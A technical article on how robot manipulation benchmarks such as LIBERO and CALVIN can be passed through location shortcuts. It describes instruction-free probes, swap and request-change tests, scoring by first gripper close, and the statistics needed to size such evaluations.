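An evaluator should compute the radius for the demonstrations as well as the test states, and note how far apart the two centres are. LIBERO generates the two sets separately, so measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other.

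### A model that cannot read

A policy could exploit cues other than object positions, so a more general check is to train a model that lacks the ability the benchmark is supposed to require and see how well it scores.

Jiang and colleagues built such a probe with about 90 million parameters, roughly an eightieth of OpenVLA's size. It consists of a pretrained image network and a small network that outputs motions. It has no language component and no pretraining on robot data. It receives a task number instead of the written instruction, so "pick up the alphabet soup" becomes task 0, and it learns a code for each number during training.

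They tested it on five benchmarks. In CALVIN, an arm attempts chains of five tasks, and the score is the average number completed. RoboTwin 2.0 has two-arm tasks, RoboCasa has kitchen tasks with varied scenes, and SimplerEnv reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation.

| Benchmark | Probe | A widely cited VLA | Best reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
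| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (tested in a new scene) | 3.24 of 5 | 2.48 of 5 | 4.78 of 5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (plain background) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |

The probe beats OpenVLA, a widely cited VLA, on every LIBERO suite. The probe's scores are somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues reported whichever saved version did best on the test. With the last saved version, the LIBERO average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%, still well above OpenVLA's.

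A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't require understanding the words of the instruction. The task number identifies the task as precisely as the sentence does, so the scores don't show that the probe ignores the request. They also don't show whether it chooses objects by location, because it has camera images and could have learned that task 0 goes with a can of a certain colour.

A published model can also treat its instructions as labels. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested X-VLA, whose RoboTwin version had learned from task names instead of sentences. It completed two training tasks in 28 and 16 of 30 episodes when given those names, but in 9 and 0 when given ordinary instructions.

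### A model that receives no request at all

Lian and colleagues removed the task number as well. Their model saw only the camera images, with nothing to indicate what anyone wanted.

| LIBERO suite | With the instruction | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Spatial result is the most surprising because the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to take, yet the model usually took the right one without it. Each arrangement of the table appeared with only one task in training, so the arrangement alone identifies the task. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one arrangement, so a model that can only guess should be right about one time in ten, as this one was.

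Jiang and colleagues' probe scored 98.8% on Goal, where it had the task number. The two experiments suggest that a policy needs to know which task it is doing on Goal, but doesn't need to understand the sentence. On the other three suites, it mostly doesn't need the task number either.

A low score is harder to interpret, because a small model may fail for lack of skill. Jiang and colleagues take the probe's poor results on RoboTwin, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv as a sign that those benchmarks have no such shortcut. There are reasons to doubt this for each of them:

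- **RoboCasa.** On 24 RoboCasa tasks with a humanoid robot, Lian and colleagues' model scored 44.6% from images alone and 47.8% with instructions. Their tasks and robot differ from Jiang and colleagues', so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a more capable model hardly needed the instructions.
- **SimplerEnv.** The training instructions there don't come from a short fixed list, so Jiang and colleagues gave this version of the probe the actual text. It scored zero anyway, which says nothing about whether a policy needs to read.
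- **RoboTwin 2.0.** Li and colleagues examined three tasks in which the arms arrange coloured or differently sized blocks. Each task has a single goal, which all its instructions paraphrase, so no instruction ever has to distinguish one block from another. With an empty instruction, six policies that had roughly matched their published scores on the two colour tasks still moved the red block first in 110 of 120 episodes, as the demonstrations do.

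A better comparison is to train the design of the policy under test three times on the same demonstrations, once with the instruction, once with a task number instead, and once with neither. If the copy with neither does nearly as well as the original, the policy needs only the scene to do the benchmark's tasks. If that copy fails and the one with the task number does well, the policy needs to be given the task but doesn't need to understand language. Both results are about what the benchmark requires, and the original policy may still have learned to use the wording of the instructions.

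### Test positions narrower than the training positions

A benchmark can also reward familiarity with one arrangement even when its training data are varied. The blocks in CALVIN's demonstrations start in many positions and orientations, but in the released test for the new scene they always start in the same ones. Comparing the files is enough to discover this.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues redrew the blocks' starting positions and orientations from the training range and changed nothing else.

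| Policy | Tasks completed, fixed blocks | Tasks completed, redrawn blocks | Complete chains, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 of 5 | 3.14 of 5 | 709, falling to 459 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 of 5 | 2.50 of 5 | 431, falling to 296 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 of 5 | 1.87 of 5 | 209, falling to 145 |

Drawing new task sequences while keeping the blocks in their fixed positions changed the scores by at most 0.11. The scores therefore depended on the positions of the blocks and very little on the particular tasks in the test.

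LIBERO-PRO moves objects to places where the policy has not seen them. The new positions lie within the range of the training data, which weakens the objection that any system does worse in unfamiliar conditions. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to overfitting, in which models become tuned to one narrow test over the years. But the score counts only completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether an arm that failed went to the wrong block or fumbled the right one.

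They found a different kind of dependence on location in SimplerEnv's block-stacking task. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%. Height is hard to judge from the benchmark's single fixed camera, so the policies may treat every block as if it were at table height. If so, a policy could choose the right block and still move the arm to the wrong height.

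### Why pooled datasets create such correlations

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Pooling them can create a correlation that no single laboratory's data contains.

Suppose the demonstrations in kitchen A involve fetching sugar and salt, which are shuffled between slots one and two. Those in kitchen B involve flour and rice, which are shuffled between slots three and four. The name carries no information about the slot within either kitchen, but it carries 1 bit in the combined data, because "sugar" implies kitchen A and therefore slot one or two. The name-and-place calculation is therefore worth running on the combined data as well as on each source.

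Xing and colleagues work out the general case. Let *u* and *v* be two factors that are independent within each of two equally large datasets, and suppose the datasets have no values of either factor in common. Knowing *v* then reveals which dataset an episode came from, and so gives exactly 1 bit about *u*. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mutual information in the combined data is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

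where *C* adds up the variety of both factors within both datasets. In the kitchens, each of the four terms is 1 bit, so *C* = 4 and the result is 0.5. If each kitchen had just one jar in one slot, *C* would be 0 and the result 1. With four jars and four slots in each kitchen, *C* rises to 8 and the result falls to about 0.33.

More variety within each kitchen makes the correlation a smaller share of the total, but it is still 1 bit. The correlation would disappear if the same jars were fetched equally often in both kitchens, because a jar's name would then no longer indicate the kitchen.

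How often each value appears in each dataset also matters. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the correlation for datasets that partly overlap, but the limit fails when the datasets share values at different frequencies. Suppose both kitchens use sugar and salt in slots one and two. In kitchen A, 90% of the requests are for sugar and, independently, 90% of the requested jars are in slot one. In kitchen B, both figures are 10%. The overlap is complete, so the limit is zero, but the combined data contain about 0.32 bits of mutual information between ingredient and slot.

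For real datasets, Xing and colleagues compare images and instructions by their *features*, lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Their measure of diversity within a dataset *D* is

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where *x* and *y* are the features of two randomly drawn episodes, and *t* sets how close two episodes must be to count as similar. If all the episodes look identical, the diversity is 1. If every pair is at a squared distance of 0.1 and *t* is 20, it is about 7.4. Drawing *x* and *y* from different datasets gives a similar measure of the *disparity* between them. Low diversity combined with high disparity means *fragmentation*: the data form tight, separate clusters.

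Xing and colleagues applied the measures to 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. The datasets were far less diverse than common image collections, and their images formed clearly separate clusters. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occurred in more than one dataset. However, the measures describe whole images and sentences, and the researchers could not measure how the positions of the requested objects were distributed. Low fragmentation would therefore not rule out a link between an object's name and its location.

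### Controlled tests of diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO's Spatial suite. They removed one of the two bowls and built two training sets, each pairing a different range of camera viewpoints with different bowl positions. Each task had 200 demonstrations. They then tested the arm with the pairings swapped, showing it bowl positions from one set through camera viewpoints from the other.

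The misleading cue here is mainly the camera viewpoint, since the bowl's position counts as task-relevant. The table has only one bowl, so the policy never has to choose between objects. An arm that fails this test may well reach for a place where a bowl used to be, but it does so because of the camera angle.

They trained three policies: π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which has no language input. Under the most fragmented conditions, all three relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance until the policies began to succeed. Increasing the number of bowl positions per set from one up to five helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction indicating which differences mattered.

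Adding variety can also make the problem worse. In one experiment, the number of viewpoints rose from 2 to 10, but each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success rate fell to zero because the viewpoint now identified the task. The same would happen in the kitchen if someone added ten slots and reserved each for a different jar.

Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real robot arm to put away either of two objects, filming each object from only one of two viewpoints. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time, and people who watched the videos scored its reliance on viewpoint at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, but no new demonstrations of the original two. Success on the original objects with swapped viewpoints rose to 75%, and the reliance score fell to 0.

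## Designing a swap test

Checking the data shows whether a policy could succeed by location alone. To find out whether a particular policy relies on location, a tester has to move an object and watch where the arm goes. In a *swap test*, the tester swaps two objects and keeps the instruction the same, so location and identity indicate different targets.

### The procedure

The shelf again holds salt, flour, sugar and rice in slots one to four, and the usual request is for sugar.

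1. **Run the original layout.** Ask for sugar with every jar in its usual slot, and confirm that the policy fetches it reliably. If the arm often drops the jar here, its later failures will be hard to interpret.
2. **Exchange the sugar and the salt.** The sugar is now in slot one and the salt in slot three. Leave the other jars, the camera, the lighting and the arm's starting pose as they were.
3. **Keep the instruction.** Use exactly the words that worked in step 1.
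4. **Record the first object the gripper closes on, and its slot.** Salt from slot three points to a location cue. Sugar from slot one points to an identity cue, or to luck.
5. **Repeat with other pairs and places.** Exchange the sugar with the flour and then with the rice, and then make each of the other jars the requested one.

A useful control is to exchange the salt and the flour, then ask for sugar. This changes how the shelf looks but leaves the sugar in place. If the arm still fetches the sugar, a failure in step 4 is less likely to be due to the unfamiliar look of a rearranged shelf.

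Repeating the test with different objects matters because a policy may find one object by its appearance and another by its location. Zhang and colleagues moved the butter and the barbecue sauce by the same 22 cm, and π0.5 went to the butter in half the episodes but never to the sauce. Testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Why a swap needs a request change

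An agent that returns to slot three after the swap could be using either the scene shortcut or the instruction shortcut. A *request-change test*, in which the tester leaves the scene unchanged and asks for a different object in it, helps to tell them apart.

The table shows which jar each kind of policy takes if the demonstrations included requests for all four jars, each in its own slot, but sugar was requested far more often than any other.

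| Policy | Original shelf, ask for sugar | Sugar and salt exchanged, ask for sugar | Original shelf, ask for rice | Salt and flour exchanged, ask for salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut | sugar | salt | **sugar** | sugar |
| Instruction shortcut | sugar | salt | rice | flour |
| Grounded | sugar | **sugar** | rice | salt |
| Random | any jar | any jar | any jar | any jar |

The swap alone distinguishes the grounded policy from the other two, and the request change alone does the same for the scene shortcut. Together they identify all three. The last column also identifies all three on its own, because each policy targets a different slot there.

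If the tester swaps the sugar and the salt and then asks for salt, the salt will be in slot three, where the scene shortcut leads anyway. A policy that ignores the request would therefore look grounded.

In LIBERO's Object suite, changing the request can be enough to separate an object's training place, its current place and its usual rival, because most objects in a scene are not at their own training places. Zhang and colleagues used the five scenes in which they could ask for an object for which all three were distinct. They took the new requests from the training instructions, so that unfamiliar wording could not explain a failure.

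*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further in changing the request. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, adds 50 new tasks to LIBERO's existing layouts. Some ask for objects that were previously only in the background, and 15 involve objects absent from the policy's training on LIBERO. These tasks test whether a policy can follow a new request, but they are a weaker test of the instruction shortcut, because the policy has no learned location to return to for an object that the demonstrations never asked for.

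Comparative psychologists run much the same test on animals and children. Brodbeck (1994) trained birds to find food that they could locate by colour pattern, position relative to other things, or absolute location in the room. Black-capped chickadees, which store food, relied mainly on absolute location, while dark-eyed juncos, which don't, showed no clear preference. *Memory for flowers in rufous hummingbirds* reports that wild hummingbirds also preferred the location of a rewarding flower to its appearance. Haun, Call and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary psychology of spatial representations in the hominidae*, found that great apes and one-year-old children preferred place, while three-year-olds preferred features. According to the Max Planck Society's *How did our ancestors' minds really work?* (2006), the experimenters hid an item either in the same place under a different object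 or under the same object in a new place, and the apes and infants could have used features but preferred not to. A swap test on a robot likewise shows only which cue the policy follows when the two conflict. A policy that sends the arm back to slot three may still be able to recognise sugar.

### Scoring the first close

Zhang and colleagues score the *first close*, which is when the policy's gripper command first changes from open to closed. They credit it to the nearest object or fixture, and if that is the requested object, the episode counts as a *reach*. For tasks that need no grasp, such as pushing a plate, they use the first contact instead of the first close. An episode counts as a *success* if it passes the benchmark's own check that the robot completed the whole task.

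Only the gripper's first close counts, because an arm can recover from a wrong choice. An arm that grabs the salt, puts it down and then finds the sugar may still complete the task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 succeeded in 57.5% of episodes but reached the target in only 55.0%.

Measuring only success would be a more serious problem, because it doesn't distinguish wrong choices from failed grasps. SmolVLA never succeeded after position changes in either the Object or the Spatial suite, but it reached the requested object 88.8% of the time in the Spatial suite and never in the Object suite.

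Fang and colleagues use a more lenient measure, the *grounding rate*, which counts an episode if the gripper touches the requested object at any point. An arm asked for the sugar would pass if it brushed against the sugar on its way to the salt. They also count contact with the object of the scene's usual task. On one set of tasks, π0's two rates were 70.9% and 37.1%, which add up to more than 100% because one episode can count for both.

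On the Spatial tasks of LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues report a grounding rate of 39.3% for π0.5, while Zhang and colleagues report a reach rate of 30.3%. The two groups measured almost the same success rate, 24.4% and 24.7%, so most of the gap between grounding and reach probably comes from how they are defined.

Crediting the nearest object can record a reach even when the gripper closes on air. For example, if the tester moves the sugar 10 cm and leaves slot three empty, the sugar may still be the nearest object when the gripper closes in slot three. Zhang and colleagues checked for this error and found that the gripper was typically about 2 cm from the centre of the credited object, and more than 15 cm away in only 0.2% of reaches. Other testers should record that distance too, and count an attempt as a miss if the distance exceeds a set limit.

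It is also worth recording where each wrong close landed. Four categories cover the swap test:

- the requested object
- its training place
- another object's training place
- anywhere else

A plain yes or no for "reach" throws away the information that identifies the shortcut.

Longer tasks may need human judgement, because a single grasp doesn't show what the robot was trying to do. Chen and colleagues had a person watch 381 episodes and label each as the original task, another learned task, a mixture, the requested task or no coherent motion. A second person independently labelled 117 of them. The two agreed 91% of the time on whether the arm had repeated a learned behaviour, but only 74% of the time on the seven finest labels. Coarse categories are more reliable here, and a report should state how often the labellers agreed.

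### When the moved object lands on a familiar place

After the swap, the sugar is in slot one, where the salt was during training. If the arm goes to slot one, it may have found the sugar, or it may have gone there because it often visits that slot.

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a policy of this kind in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*. They swapped the target with each of the five other objects in LIBERO's Object scenes, so that every target was tested in six places. OpenVLA succeeded only at the two places where requested objects had been in training, and never in more than half of the ten attempts. The arm seemed to choose one of those two places at random and go there, whatever object was there. If the target had been moved only between those two places, the policy would have appeared to find it up to half the time.

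Zhang and colleagues use a *conservative criterion*, under which a reach does not count if the swap has moved the requested object to another task's training location. This happened in two of their five swap tasks. π0.5 closed on the requested object in 42 of 200 episodes, but 14 of those were in these two tasks, so 28 count.

The rate also depends on which episodes are included. Keeping all 200 gives 14%, a cautious lower figure because it counts every doubtful reach as a failure. Dropping the two tasks leaves 28 of 120 episodes, or 23%, which is the better estimate for the tasks with clear results. Zhang and colleagues use both conventions in different places, so a reader comparing their figures has to check which one applies.

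On the jar shelf, the conservative criterion would reject every swap, because each slot was some jar's place in training. One solution is to add a fifth slot that never held a requested jar, though a failure there might only mean that the arm can't handle a new position. Another is to move the sugar to slots one, two and four in turn. A policy that visits familiar slots at random will find the sugar about as often as chance predicts, while a grounded policy will follow it to each slot.

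### Supporting tests

A swap shows which cue wins. Other changes to the shelf help to explain why, or rule out an innocent explanation.

| Test | What the tester does | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Graded displacement | Moves the sugar by increasing distances and leaves slot three empty | How far the camera image can draw the arm away from the training place |
| Removal | Takes the sugar away and asks for it | Whether the arm reaches without seeing the object |
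| Replacement | Puts pepper in slot three, with no sugar on the shelf | Whether the contents of the slot matter |
| Nonsense or empty request | Types "xxx", or nothing | What the scene alone leads the policy to do |
| Usual object removed | Takes the sugar away and asks for salt | Whether the usual object was drawing the arm away |
| Held-out pairing | Tests an object in a place that the policy knows only from other objects | Trouble with a new combination, as opposed to a new place |
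| Swap and shift | Exchanges sugar and salt, then moves the salt 10 cm | Replay of fixed coordinates, as opposed to choice by slot |

**Graded displacement**, or moving objects by different distances, matters because a policy can correct small errors without identifying the object it is reaching for. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects to six new positions each, some less than 20 cm from the training position and some more than 30 cm away. π0, which hardly ever left the training position in the swap test, reached 42.5% of the objects moved less than 20 cm and none of those moved more than 30 cm. A test with only short moves would have made it look partly grounded. Leaving the old position empty also ensures that no other object there can attract the gripper.

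**Removal and replacement** make striking videos but are weaker evidence than a swap. Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing and asked for it, and the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm took the soup. But neither request had a right answer, because the demonstrations never showed what to do when the object is missing. Even a policy that looks for salad dressing must still act, and it might take whatever resembles the bottle most. In a swap, the right object is available, so taking the wrong one is much harder to explain if the policy is looking for the object.

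**Nonsense requests** have a similar problem, because a policy that defaults to its usual task when given gibberish may still respond to a request it can interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that strings such as "xxx" produced nearly the same motion as the real instruction, which suggests that the scene is enough to trigger the usual task. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5's grasps centred on the usual object when it had no instruction, but spread between the usual object and the requested one when it was given a new request. The words therefore had some influence that an empty request could not have revealed.

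Removing the usual object tests whether it competes with the requested one. When Fang and colleagues removed it and repeated the same requests, the average grounding rate of three policies rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Some of the earlier failures therefore occurred because the policies were drawn to the familiar object, not because they couldn't find or reach the requested one.

**Held-out pairings** combine a familiar object with a familiar position where the robot never saw it in training. This answers the objection that any robot does badly in a new place. If a policy learned from an unchanging shelf with requests for all four jars, an ordinary swap is enough, because the arm has often been to slot one but never for sugar. A policy that learned from varied shelves needs more planning, because an ordinary swap may recreate an arrangement from its training data. The tester must keep one combination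 out of the demonstrations from the start, for instance by never showing the sugar in slot four. In tests with a real arm, Chen and colleagues found that one of their training layouts overlapped with the swap they wanted to test, so they trained separate models without that layout.

**A swap with a small shift** tests whether an arm that goes to slot three is replaying fixed coordinates or aiming at whatever object it sees there. The tester swaps the sugar and the salt, moves the salt 10 cm from the sugar's old position, and asks for sugar. An arm that replays fixed coordinates closes on empty space. An arm that chooses by slot but aims with its camera closes on the shifted salt. A grounded policy goes to the sugar. Chen and colleagues ran nine such trials with π0.5, and the arm followed the shifted wrong object in all nine.

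### Nuisance and counterfactual changes

Robustness tests change many things besides position, and what matters for this fault is whether the change calls for a different action. Let $a^*(s,\ell)$ be the action that the scene *s* and the instruction *ℓ* require, ignoring small differences in how the arm carries it out. Chen and colleagues mark a change to a new scene $s'$ and instruction $\ell'$ with

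$$\Delta_a = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a^*(s',\ell') = a^*(s,\ell) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\Delta_a = 0$, the old action is still right and the change is a *nuisance change*, such as a new tablecloth. If $\Delta_a = 1$, the robot must act differently and the change is *counterfactual*. Swapping the sugar and the salt is counterfactual when the request is for sugar.

LIBERO-PRO contains both kinds. Zhou and colleagues describe five changes:

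| Change in LIBERO-PRO | What differs from the original task | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Colour, texture or size of objects | Nuisance |
| Position | Where objects stand | Counterfactual |
| Semantic | Wording of the instruction, with the same meaning | Nuisance |
| Task | Which object or action the instruction asks for | Counterfactual |
| Environment | Background, lighting and textures | Nuisance |

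Testers can combine these changes, except for task changes, which have to be made alone because a combination might be impossible to carry out. Chen and colleagues call the position change "Swap". They left out the environment change because the public release lacks the files for it.

Consider a robot that always goes to slot three. It passes every nuisance test and fails every counterfactual one. With *m* nuisance tests and *n* counterfactual tests of equal weight, its average score is

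$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

The average is 60% across LIBERO-PRO's five changes. If the tester adds four more nuisance changes, such as camera noise or a different table, the average rises to 78% even though the robot is the same.

Averages over real results hide the fault in the same way. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the Object suite, a version of GR00T scored 97.6% with reworded instructions, 86.0% with altered objects, 9.0% with changed tasks and 0% after swaps. The average is 48%, the same as for a policy that copes with each kind of change about half the time.

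A high score on nuisance changes isn't evidence that a policy uses identity. Recolouring the sugar jar changes its identity cue but not its location, so a robot that goes by location is the least likely to be affected. Nuisance tests are still useful as a control. If a policy handles new colours and wording but fails after a swap, general fragility is unlikely to explain the failure.

Each episode needs its own label, based on the action it requires, because the same change can be of different kinds in different tasks. Exchanging the salt and the flour is a nuisance change for a robot asked for sugar but a counterfactual one for a robot asked for salt. Moving the sugar by 10 cm requires a different motion but not a different choice, so an arm can pass by only correcting its aim. Chen and colleagues calculated how often π0.5 fell back on a learned behaviour. The share rose from 69% to 87%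 when they excluded such shifts and reworded descriptions of a location, because the familiar behaviour could still be right in those cases.

### Impossible layouts and layouts that never change

Some rearrangements create tasks that no tested policy completes. Zhang and colleagues found that none of ten methods succeeded even once on six of the 20 Goal and Spatial tasks with changed positions. In five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in at least 60% of episodes, so its failures there usually weren't caused by choosing the wrong object.

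The usual safeguard is to run a hand-programmed controller that receives the true object positions. If it can't complete the rearranged task, either the layout or the controller is at fault. A real shelf also needs a visibility check, since a policy can't find the sugar if the flour hides it from the camera. In some of their displacement tests, Zhang and colleagues discarded start states where the object had settled more than 3 cm from its intended place or was touching something other than the table or floor.

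A simulator can also undo the swap without warning. If a tester edits the positions in a LIBERO task file but then loads the benchmark's saved start states, the objects return to their usual places, and the policy passes without being tested on the swapped layout. Looking at the first camera image of each episode is enough to catch this.

Pang and colleagues avoided the problem by skipping the saved states and resetting the simulator afresh for every trial. The fresh reset slightly changed the positions of the objects, the basket and the gripper, and OpenVLA then succeeded in at most half of the trials even on the original layouts, compared with 88.4% on the same suite with the saved states. The reset itself may therefore have disturbed the policy, and its apparently random choice between two places might not occur under the usual conditions. This is the reason for step 1 of the procedure.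 The baseline should use the same reset as the swap, and a poor baseline needs an explanation before the test continues.

### The instruction fault in LIBERO-PRO

In an appendix to their September 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code. For the semantic and task changes, the benchmark writes the new instruction into a language field inside each task file, but the code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the old wording. The policy therefore received the original instruction, while the simulator scored it on the changed task.

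In the jar shelf example, this would be like asking the robot for sugar but writing "rice" on the score sheet. A robot that follows the instruction brings sugar and gets no credit. Its result is the same as that of a robot with a scene shortcut, which would have brought sugar whatever it was asked for.

The fault distorts the two kinds of change in opposite directions:

- **Task scores come out too low.** A policy that obeys the request it receives fails, so a score near zero says nothing about whether it can follow a new request.
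- **Semantic scores can come out too high.** The policy never sees the new wording, so the test repeats the original task and can't reveal any sensitivity to phrasing.

The position and object changes keep the original instruction, so the fault doesn't affect them. It therefore doesn't affect swap results from the released code.

The semantic and task results that Zhou and colleagues report for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 in the LIBERO-PRO paper may be wrong, as may those of any later work that ran the released code without correcting it. The nonsense-request demonstrations would also be in doubt if the strings went through the same code, because the policy would then have received the ordinary instruction. Fang and colleagues' result with empty instructions is separate evidence that the scene can lead a policy to perform the usual task.

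The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault, and Chen and colleagues followed the recommended fix of reading the instruction from the language field. With that fix, π0.5 scored between 11.0% and 53.0% on the changed tasks, depending on the suite. The weakness is real, but a near-zero score from the uncorrected code would exaggerate it. The semantic scores stayed above 90%, so π0.5 seems to tolerate rewording.

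For other papers, comparing scores can hint at whether the model received the new instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 29.6% of task changes, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. Chen and colleagues' corrected results for the same suites average 28.4%. The two averages are close, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues' code also delivered the new instructions.

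To check their correction, Chen and colleagues wrote a controller that reads the object's name from the text the policy would receive and fetches that object using its true position. It succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes with changed tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 scored 11.0%. The requests were therefore reaching the policy, and most of the tasks were possible. A simpler precaution, which works on any robot, real or simulated, is to save the exact text that reaches the policy in every episode and compare it with the request used for scoring.

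## How many trials to run and what the result supports

A swap test produces counts, such as 28 reaches in 120 trials. How much these counts support depends on the number of trials and how much the trials differed from one another.

### No wrong picks in 50 trials

Suppose a robot takes the right jar in all 50 swapped trials. Its true rate of wrong picks may still be above zero, since a robot that errs 2% of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of a clean run of 50. The usual upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

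$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

An agent that makes no wrong picks in 50 trials could still have a wrong-pick rate of up to about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. One wrong pick in 50 would raise the limit to 9.1%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 trials with no wrong picks.

That is a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions, would extend to 7.1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the two-sided interval and gives 83.2% as the lower limit on the true success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials.

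Comparing two policies takes more trials when their success rates are close. The same survey estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which left an 11% probability that the second was actually better.

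### The same start state before and after

A paired comparison runs each start state twice, once before the change and once after. Bhatia and colleagues report figures for 30 start states, using a lookup controller that always reached for a fixed position.

| | Succeeded after the soup moved | Failed after the soup moved |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 8 | 17 |
| Failed before | 2 | 3 |

The 11 start states with the same outcome both times give no information about the direction of change. If moving the soup made no difference, each of the other 19 would be equally likely to change either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 19 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 2:

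$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{19}{0} + \binom{19}{1} + \binom{19}{2}}{2^{19}} = \frac{382}{524{,}288} \approx 0.0007$$

The factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses this exact form when fewer than 25 paired outcomes differ. The test can reach the 5% level only if at least six pairs differ, since even a five-to-none split gives p = 0.0625.

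Here the controller's success rate fell by 50 percentage points (15 fewer successes in 30 trials), with an approximate 95% interval of 27 to 73 points. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this drop.

Pairing also requires that only the layout changes between the two runs. Jiang and colleagues ran ten LIBERO tasks on two types of processor, with the same policy, seeds and start states. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and in five the difference reached the camera images and the policy's actions. Running the original layout twice would show how many outcomes change even when the layout doesn't.

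### A policy that finds some objects

In the swap tasks with clear results, π0.5 reached the requested object in 28 of 120 trials, or 23%. The Wilson interval is a good choice for such a rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For $\hat p$ = 28/120, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 32%. π0.5 seems to choose by identity sometimes, but much less than half the time. Some of the 28 reaches may be luck, because the arm also closed on other objects away from the training places.

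The interval treats the 120 trials as independent, although they involved only three requested objects. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 50 start states for each of ten objects.

| Requested object | Reaches in 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Cream cheese | 50 |
| Butter | 25 |
| Alphabet soup | 21 |
| Orange juice | 14 |
| Each of the six others | 0 |

The swap moved the cream cheese and the butter each to a place that another task used in training, so reaches for them are doubtful evidence. Even without those two, results differ greatly by object, so trials on the soup are weak evidence about the ketchup.

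The pooled rate is 22%, with a Wilson interval of 19% to 26%, which is a fair estimate for these ten objects in these layouts. A prediction for other, similar objects should count each object as one observation, which widens the interval to between zero and roughly 46%. For that prediction, the 500 trials give about as much information as 15 trials with a different object each time.

When Zhang and colleagues reran all 500 trials with different random noise in the policy, the rate only changed from 22.0% to 22.6%, so more repeats would hardly have helped.

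### Spreading a fixed budget

Suppose a tester runs *k* trials on each of *m* object pairs. The variance of the average reach rate is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}$$

where *τ*² is how much the true rate varies between pairs and *σ*² is how much outcomes vary within a pair. With a fixed total of *mk* trials, the second term stays the same, so only more pairs can reduce the variance. If pairs vary as much as π0.5's ten objects did, 100 trials on two pairs give a standard error of about 24 percentage points. Five trials on each of 20 pairs give about 8.

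On the jar shelf, each of the four jars can swap places with any of the other three, which makes 12 combinations of requested jar and partner. Together, these swaps put every jar in every slot. A total of 96 trials allows eight per combination, each starting with the jars shifted slightly and the arm in a different pose.

However, eight trials show little about any one combination. With no wrong picks in eight, the true rate of wrong picks could still be 31%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, advises at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks, because ten trials leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the rate is near 50%. If one combination stands out, the tester should run a new batch on it and report that batch separately, since the most extreme result among twelve combinations is partly luck.

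Trials that are not independent can provide less evidence than their number suggests. Jiang and colleagues' 288 baseline episodes on a block-stacking task came from 24 start states repeated 12 times each, and they acknowledge that their intervals do not account for this. Attempts are also dependent when a robot fetches several jars without a reset, because each attempt starts with the shelf as the previous one left it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of continuous factory work, recommends treating each whole run as one unit or accounting for the dependence within runs.

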